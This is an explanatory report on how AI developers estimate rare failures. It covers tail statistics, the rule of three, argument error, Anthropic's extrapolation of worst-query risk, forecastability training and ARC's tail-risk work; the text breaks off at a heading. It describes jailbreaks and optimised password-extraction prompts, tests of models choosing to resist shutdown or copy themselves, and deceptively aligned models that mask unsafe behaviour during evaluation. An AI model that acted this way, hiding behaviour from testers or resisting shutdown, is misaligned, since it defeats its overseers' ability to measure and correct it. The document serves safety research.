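# How AI developers reason about chance, rare disasters and rapid improvement

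## Chance, rare disasters and deep uncertainty: the ideas needed

Risk analysis means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now do a version of this before they release a new model. Their main products are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The harms that worry developers most, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control, are rare or have never happened, so there are few past cases from which to estimate their likelihood. Developers therefore borrow ideas that engineers, doctors, economists and physicists worked out for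 aircraft software, surgery, climate change and nuclear weapons.

### Chance and ignorance

A language model is random by design. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one at random. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer ninety-nine times and a harmful one on the hundredth. Training is also partly random. Developers start a model from random numbers and feed it data in shuffled order, so two runs of the same training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Users can also send whatever they like, so future requests are in effect draws from an enormous population, only part of which the developer has seen.

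Developers could manage all this if they knew the odds. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or chance. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are also uncertain, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. Throwing the die many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

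Uncertainty about advanced AI comes more from ignorance than from chance, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot inspect a model's internal numbers. Developers "grow" a model by fitting billions of those numbers to data, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. A model's behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings or users.

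A Bayesian analyst, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can combine chance and ignorance into a single figure. This is convenient, but it makes a 1% failure rate measured over a million trials look the same as a 1% guess. The difference matters because chance tends to average out over many uses, while a wrong guess is wrong for every copy of the model at once.

### Thin tails and fat tails

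Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Paté-Cornell considers this an insufficient definition of risk because a cautious decision maker gives extreme losses more weight than an average does. She would also include extreme outcomes in the calculation even when their probabilities look small. How much these outcomes matter depends on how fast probability falls as losses grow.

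In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of an outcome falls very fast as the outcome gets more extreme. On the bell curve (normal distribution), a result six standard deviations above the average is more than a million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) defines a fat tail more exactly, as one whose probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the power law, under which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power.

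With a power of 1.5, a loss ten times larger is 10^1.5, or about 32, times rarer. If every incident costs at least $1 million, the average loss is $3 million. An exponential distribution with the same average provides a thin-tailed comparison.

| Loss of at least | Chance per incident, power law | Chance per incident, exponential | Share of the power law's expected harm from losses this large |
|---|---|---|---|
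| $10 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 28 | 32% |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 trillion | 10% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | effectively zero | 3% |

The two distributions are nearly indistinguishable at $10 million, and someone with a record of a few dozen incidents would struggle to tell which one produced it. Even a record of 200 incidents has about an 82% chance of containing no loss of $100 million or more, although such losses account for a tenth of the expected harm.

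The tail in this example is heavy but not quite dominant. Each tenfold step up in size brings ten times the loss at a thirty-second of the frequency, so it adds about a third as much expected harm as the step below. Small changes in the assumptions can make the tail dominant. If the power is 1, every step adds the same amount and the average has no finite value. If the power stays at 1.5 but badness grows with the square of the loss, because a society can recover from ten small disasters more easily than from one ten times as large, each step adds about three times as much as the step below. The total then depends mostly on the largest possible disaster.

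Weitzman's main result is that ignorance alone can fatten a distribution's tail. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, a measure of its spread, is unknown. An analyst has n past observations and a prior belief that favours no particular scale. When the analyst averages over all the spreads the data allow, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, whose far tail follows a power law with exponent n + k, where k is the strength of the prior knowledge.

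A simpler version shows the mechanism. If the spread is certain, an outcome six standard deviations out has a chance of about one in a billion. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the true spread is three times as wide. On that wider curve, the same outcome is only two standard deviations out. Its overall chance rises to about one in 440, almost entirely because the spread might be wider.

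More data thin the tail, because n is in the exponent, but no finite amount brings back the bell curve. Extreme events also yield the fewest observations. Under a standard assumption about people's aversion to loss, Weitzman finds that the expected cost of the uncertainty becomes infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. Weitzman gets a finite answer only by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, and the answer then depends heavily on the limit. The infinite result is therefore a poor guide to policy. Even so, a spread estimated from a handful of observations understates the chance of extremes if the analyst treats it as exact.

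### What a clean record can support

Often the record contains no failures. After n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated the rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

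If a product passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If it has a mass audience, it could still fail up to 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure per billion uses, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

The limit can mislead people who treat it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that conservative 95% bounds may backfire in later calculations. If an analyst multiplies five of them along a chain of events, the product is no longer a 95% bound. The paper advises being "candid" rather than conservative, which means putting all the available information into the estimate and carrying the full range of uncertainty forward.

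The trials also need to be independent, and ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty requests are closer to fifty trials than to ten thousand. The rule uses only a count of failures, so it leaves out near misses. Paté-Cornell cites the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, where several near misses came before the blowout and the crew hoped that a well that had not yet failed catastrophically would not do so on their watch.

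Software engineers worked through the same arithmetic decades ago. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures of some aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that a program met the target. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. Under those assumptions, a program that has run for t hours without failure has exactly a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

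An observer who starts with strong beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but it then rests mostly on those beliefs rather than on the testing. In one example, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before testing begins.

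Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testers first find the faults that show up often, and the remaining ones show up rarely. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

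Bridge builders can overload a structure and infer that it will hold under normal weight. Software can't be tested this way, because it tends to fail on odd combinations of events and no single measurable stress predicts when. Building several versions and letting them vote helps less than one might hope, because an input that makes one version fail is often hard for the others too. This is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or affects many copies at once. When such failures are possible, multiplying the small failure probabilities of the individual safeguards doesn't give the probability that they all fail together.

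Cheap computing lets an AI developer run millions of tests overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast simulation had eased the statistical problem. The main limit is then doubt about the test itself, such as whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the automatic check detects failures. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical ceiling on what anyone could validate, and they thought it absurd to apply the same ceiling to every system.

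There are large doubts about the test for AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that users can make an effectively unlimited variety of requests to a general-purpose model, so no finite set of tests covers them. Navaie also treats aviation's one-in-a-billion target as an analogy only, since AI lacks the accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions that give such a number meaning. When tests produce no failures, developers can still try to forecast failures from the worst results, as researchers at Anthropic have done.

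### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where testing cannot reach, people calculate. A calculation can be mistaken, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake may matter more than the result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the reasoning in one line. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it is false, so the total probability of disaster splits into two parts:

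P(X) = P(X if A is true) × P(A is true) + P(X if A is false) × P(A is false)

A safety report supplies only P(X if A is true), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind a probability estimate is wrong.

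Scientific arguments may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a particle accelerator in New York creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

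The most famous calculation of this kind dates from the 1940s, when physicists discussing a hydrogen bomb at Berkeley asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a far larger one that engulfed the world. A participant recalled for Web of Stories that J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, about the worry, and that Compton took it seriously. The fear was that nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Three scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they chose values that would exaggerate the danger. Even so, they found that energy losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains",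 as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work highly desirable.

People later disagreed about how probable this was. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in a 1975 letter. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, rejected it outright: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In the terms of the formula, Bethe was asserting that P(X if A is true) is zero. If that term is zero, the total can still be above zero, but all the risk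 comes from the chance of a mistake in the physics.

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but Los Alamos made a serious mistake in another calculation. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Data on lithium-7 were limited at the time. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) notes that a paper published on the day of the test estimated one of the relevant reactions at about a seventh of the modern value, though that estimate covered only a single reaction channel.

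An unsound argument can mean that the true risk is lower or higher than stated. But when the stated probability is one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because there is far more room above it than below. Doubt lowers an estimate near certainty. One objection to the formula is that every argument might contain a flaw, so the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a mechanism by which dropping a pencil ends the world, and that not dropping it is as likely to do so. They also note that having several independent arguments for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all of them fail. Applying the formula to their own method, they find that even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the risk in their example is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

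The weak spot in the formula is the probability of disaster given a flaw, which nobody knows how to estimate. If it is one in a million, the total in the worked example falls to two in a billion, which is hardly worth worrying about. The formula therefore identifies the number in dispute but can't settle the risk, and safety reports usually leave that number out. A physicist's spoken estimate for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, was below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that a number that small conveys little when the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

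Correcting for argument error makes little difference to the probabilities of disaster that people put forward for AI, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes as "very far from tiny". It might turn 10% into 10.001%. The correction matters a great deal for narrower claims, such as that a particular safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. When an estimate is that high, an error in the argument would mostly mean that the true risk is lower. The comparison with Compton is also looser than the name suggests, because the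 physicists of the 1940s had a theory of how energy leaves hot air, and nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI more capable than its makers would behave.

### Deep uncertainty and systems that change quickly

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. This is a more severe kind of uncertainty than that of a loaded die, where everyone at least agrees that there are six faces and that more throws would reveal the probabilities. Most long-run questions about advanced AI involve deep uncertainty. Analysts can still offer a probability, and often should, but it may depend more on the choice of model than on any evidence. For this reason, some decision methods do not rely on a single probability.

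Rapid improvement makes all of this harder because the system being tested keeps changing. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure rate. To count ten thousand failure-free tests of last year's model towards its successor, a developer has to argue that both belong to one reference class, the set of past trials used to calculate a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors, since the sample may be too small or the new product may not belong to the old population at all. More testing of the old product can fix only the first. They knew of no convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software.

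Engineers can reasonably carry evidence forward from one version of a system to the next if they improve a trusted design in small steps and keep each version in service long enough to build up a convincing record. Even then, a repair can introduce a new fault. An AI developer that makes large jumps in ability and replaces its models every few months meets neither condition.

A developer might argue that its methods have produced eight safe models, so the ninth should be safe too. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models, the ninth therefore has a nine-in-ten chance of being safe and a one-in-ten chance of falling short. They thought such figures were probably optimistic, because the formula treats each new product as another draw from the same population.

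A more capable model may also change what a test measures. Navaie warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, which makes a pass weaker evidence than it looks. To do that, a model needs some evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it may be in a test. If an earlier model could not tell a test from ordinary use but its successor can, the same clean result supports a weaker conclusion about the successor.

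## Anthropic's forecasts of rare harmful outputs from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how to use a test of a few hundred or a few thousand queries to learn about a model that will answer billions. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a row, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on its failure rate whether it nearly complied with ten of them or with none. The researchers also used these near misses in their forecasts.

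### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one reply sampled from the model for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. For a query x and a behaviour B:

p(x) = P(a sampled reply shows B, given the query x)

A single reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but a prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), can be anything from 0 to 1. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) may fail a hundred times in a row and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

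Estimating p(x) by sampling replies to x and counting the harmful ones requires many samples when p(x) is small. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one exact harmful sentence and computed the probability that the model would produce it. This takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer.

They then turn each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

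ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. An elicitation probability of one in 100 million gives a score of about −2.9, and a probability of 37% gives a score of 0. The double logarithm compresses probabilities that differ by dozens of orders of magnitude into a narrow range of scores.

The next step borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. One of its main theorems states that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm is then close to a straight line at the top of the range:

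log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative

To find a and b, they rank the m test queries by score and treat the highest as a one-in-(m + 1) query, the second highest as a two-in-(m + 1) query, and so on. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. To forecast the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

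Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

Together, these formulas make −log Q_p(n) proportional to n^(1/a), a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a constant factor.

In an invented example, a test makes 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and gets no harmful replies. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. The corresponding scores are −2.91 and −2.63, so a is about −8.0 and b about −27.9. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, as it does from 8 to 6 between 100 and 1,000 queries.

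| Number of queries (invented example) | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

Anthropic would forecast from a test with no harmful outputs that at least one of a billion users will find a request that produces a harmful output about one time in twelve.

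Jones and colleagues call the probability in the right-hand column the worst-query risk. They use the same line to forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n replies is harmful when each query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

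The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The case for the Gumbel family rests partly on an analogy. During training, a model's prediction error tends to fall as a power law in the amount of computation, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries is a little like optimising for longer. Because this is an intuition, experiments are needed to show whether the method is credible.

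### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded any query that already contained the key word of the answer. They then scored the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models underlying them, and repeatedly split them into a small test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a "deployment" set of 10,000 to 90,000. Because they knew every score in the larger set, they could check each forecast.

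A second set of experiments covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its purposes. With each prompt, the model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

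For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolated from it. This method, which they call log-normal, relies on typical queries, while the Gumbel method relies on the ten worst. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast missed, converted from their average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
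|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The forecasts missed by a factor of 47 on average, but the true worst-query risks ranged from about 10^-40 to nearly 1, and a few very bad forecasts pulled the average up. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share was 86%. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the typical miss from a factor of about 105 to about 22, but hardly improved the log-normal method.

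The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous substances 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72%.

The results for misaligned actions are less impressive than they look in the table. A developer needs a forecast most when no system prompt in the test has made the model prefer the misaligned option. In those cases the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers also measured misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does with real tools and an open-ended task.

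In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of up to 10,000 queries. They counted the replies that contained the key word of the harmful answer, whatever the wording. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. When no test query produced the key word more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

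The researchers also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. They had to decide whether to spend their budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

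None of these experiments went beyond about a thousandfold increase, and the largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, which means extending the line only a little on a logarithmic plot. The method may work at that scale, but only if the line stays straight over a range nobody has tested.

Pernice and Aranguri argue in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that each new sample in the Jones experiments is a new prompt, so the power law may depend more on how harmful the prompts in a collection are than on the randomness of the model's outputs. The red-teaming experiment gives this some support. In one example, the worst-query risk rose faster with the number of queries when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them than when the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku did. A forecast therefore applies to a model with a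 particular source of queries, and a developer who changes the source needs to fit a new line.

### When the test misses a rare kind of query

The experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same source. Even then, a small test can miss a kind of query that a large deployment will contain. Suppose, in the invented example, that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one. The developer would forecast a worst-query risk of one in 2,400 when the true figure is one in two, and could not detect the mistake from the test results. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the line would describe only the ordinary queries.

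In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) looked for underestimates in real data. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven openly available models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Forecasts based on tests of 44 prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

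These are harsh conditions for the method. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 test queries and found that more queries improved accuracy. Each factor also comes from the deployment size at which the forecast did worst. Larger tests don't reliably produce underestimates either. In a related experiment on one of the smaller models, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. So a developer can't assume the error will go in a particular direction or correct for it with a fixed safety factor.

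The forecasts become even less reliable if deployment queries come from a different source than the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard overall measures of difference while their worst cases differ by any amount. This is possible because a handful of very dangerous queries barely changes an average over millions. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking and that users find new applications as models improve.

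### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the forecast's error comes from. Let M be the number of test queries and N the number of deployment queries. The forecast of the highest deployment score, minus the actual highest score, is

T + C − G + a remainder

The rank term, T, is sampling noise. The method treats the worst of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but its true rarity varies by chance and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The fitted line therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are and climbs too steeply. With ten scores in the fit, this makes the forecast too high on average, whatever the size of the deployment. This would explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, under its original title *Training ML Models with Predictable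 Failures*, called over-prediction "the safety-favorable direction", since a forecast that is too high takes up a developer's time but doesn't cause an accident.

The curvature term, C, comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster, as in a fat-tailed distribution of scores. The occupancy term, G, is the error from a rare, high-risk kind of query that the test missed. It always lowers the forecast, and it can easily outweigh the upward bias from T.

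Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple straight-line forecast becomes accurate. They argue that the usual response to a bad forecast, building a better forecaster, can't work when a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Importance sampling, which tests likely failures more often and corrects for the oversampling afterwards, would find more failures, but deliberately causing severe ones may itself be dangerous.

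During training they take a large pool of queries and, at each step, split it at random into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the mock test and compare it with the actual scores at every rank j that lies beyond the test's range. The training objective, which they call the forecastability loss, is

L = Σⱼ wⱼ (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

where wⱼ is the weight on each rank. A further term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. A model could also make its forecasts come true by behaving worse on common queries, so the training blocks any part of an update that would raise a query's risk score.

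#### The password game

In the first proof of concept, Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, received a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. The risk score was based on the probability that the next token was the password. Each of 40 passwords had 1,870 prompts that tried to extract it, six of which ended in strings of tokens that a search algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal it. Each mock test had 44 prompts and each mock deployment had 891, so a test usually contained none of the optimised prompts, while a deployment usually contained some.

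Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on the other seven. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of roughly eight. Training the model directly to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by a factor below 6, as did a statistical correction to the forecasts of the untrained model.

Both kinds of training cut the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. But forecastability training did less damage to the model, which still answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the models trained directly on secrecy answered between zero and nine.

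#### The gridworld

The other experiment used an agent that learns by trial and error to cross an eight-by-eight grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. A mock test of 96 layouts would include a trapped layout only about one time in seven, while a mock deployment of 1,920 would include three on average. The risk score was the agent's regret, which is how far its expected result fell short of the best possible one.

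Forecastability training and training the agent only to perform better each reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 14. Forecastability training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum added a statistical correction to both methods, which raised its factor to 52 and the other method's to 26. The worst regret in deployment fell to less than a third of its starting value.

#### What the training does and doesn't fix

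A developer needs examples of the rare kind of query before it can train on them. The password training pool contained optimised prompts, and the gridworld pool contained trapped layouts. The improvement carried over to new passwords and layouts, but neither experiment tested a kind of attack that was missing from the pool. A developer that already has a collection of dangerous prompts could also include them directly in the test.

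Some of the gain is also less useful than it looks. When training pushes every score far down, it tends to squeeze the scores together, and a narrow range is easier to forecast whether or not the line is straight. On a harder version of the password game, the main method improved the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this squeezing, the factor was 0.20, meaning the forecast got worse. They regard the adjustment as one of several possible diagnostics. A gentler version of the training changed the model much less and improved the error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the adjustment. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the gentler version improved the error by a factor of about 3.2 with or without the adjustment.

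It is also unclear whether the improvement holds for larger models. In a first run on a model with 8 billion parameters, the improvement was only a factor of 1.4, partly because that model revealed the password so often that failures were no longer rare. In another series of runs on real toxic prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 runs at four model sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum then found that the models they checked had collapsed and mostly produced asterisks, so they don't count those runs as evidence. A model that writes only asterisks is very predictable, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the model still works.

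### Release decisions and new models

No developer has publicly reported basing a release decision on such a forecast. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, presents the method as a way for developers to act before deployment but does not describe a release in which Anthropic used it.

OpenAI does use a forecast before release, but it works differently. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has started to simulate deployments alongside its other safety checks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe taking past conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, having the new model write the next reply and counting how often it misbehaves. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends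 Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the results have informed deployment decisions.

The simulation predicts fairly common faults reasonably well. In tests with GPT-5 models, it correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Researchers at OpenAI found that even public WildChat conversations gave useful predictions, 95% of which were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. But the method counts failures directly, and according to The Daily Pac it can't measure those rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Jones and colleagues hoped to predict such rare failures by extrapolation.

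Replacing the model invalidates a tail forecast, because the slope and intercept both come from the old model's ten highest scores, and the new model may fail to refuse entirely different queries. A developer also cannot carry over a correction from one model to the next. Among Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, Schwarzer and Niekum found a worst underestimate of 55-fold for the smallest version, fivefold for the next smallest (1 billion parameters) and 246-fold for the largest (27 billion). Their experiments also show that even extra safety training can change the shape of the tail.

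The developer can keep the old queries and score them again on the new model. This takes little compute when the score is the probability of a fixed sentence, but much more when it requires hundreds of sampled replies to every query. The new line is then valid for the requests people made of the old model, but a more capable model may attract requests that nobody thought to make before. OpenAI's simulation has a similar weakness, since it replays conversations people had with a predecessor.

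## Estimating failure probabilities too small to measure by sampling

Anthropic's forecasts extrapolate from the worst queries in a test to a larger set of queries. Researchers also try to calculate a single tiny probability directly, such as the chance that a model responds to a random input with a catastrophic action. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent misalignment.

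ARC set out the problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Training improves a model's average behaviour, so it may do little about failures too rare to appear in the training examples. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause it. But if the red team finds no such inputs, that doesn't prove none exist. Users may try inputs the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than the developer did.

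ARC worries most about a deceptively aligned model, which has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training. Even a model that is very good at telling training from real use would probably make an occasional mistake. A red team might never see one, but these mistakes would make catastrophic behaviour far more probable than in a harmless model. A harmless model is very unlikely to cause something as complicated as a catastrophe by accident. ARC therefore wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an example, and a rough estimate would be enough to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one.

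The calculation needs a distribution D that generates inputs, a model M, and a detector C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn at random from D

If the probability of failure is far below 1/n, sampling n random inputs will almost always give an estimate of zero. When n is much smaller than 10 billion, random sampling therefore can't distinguish a failure probability of one in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion.

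### How importance sampling works

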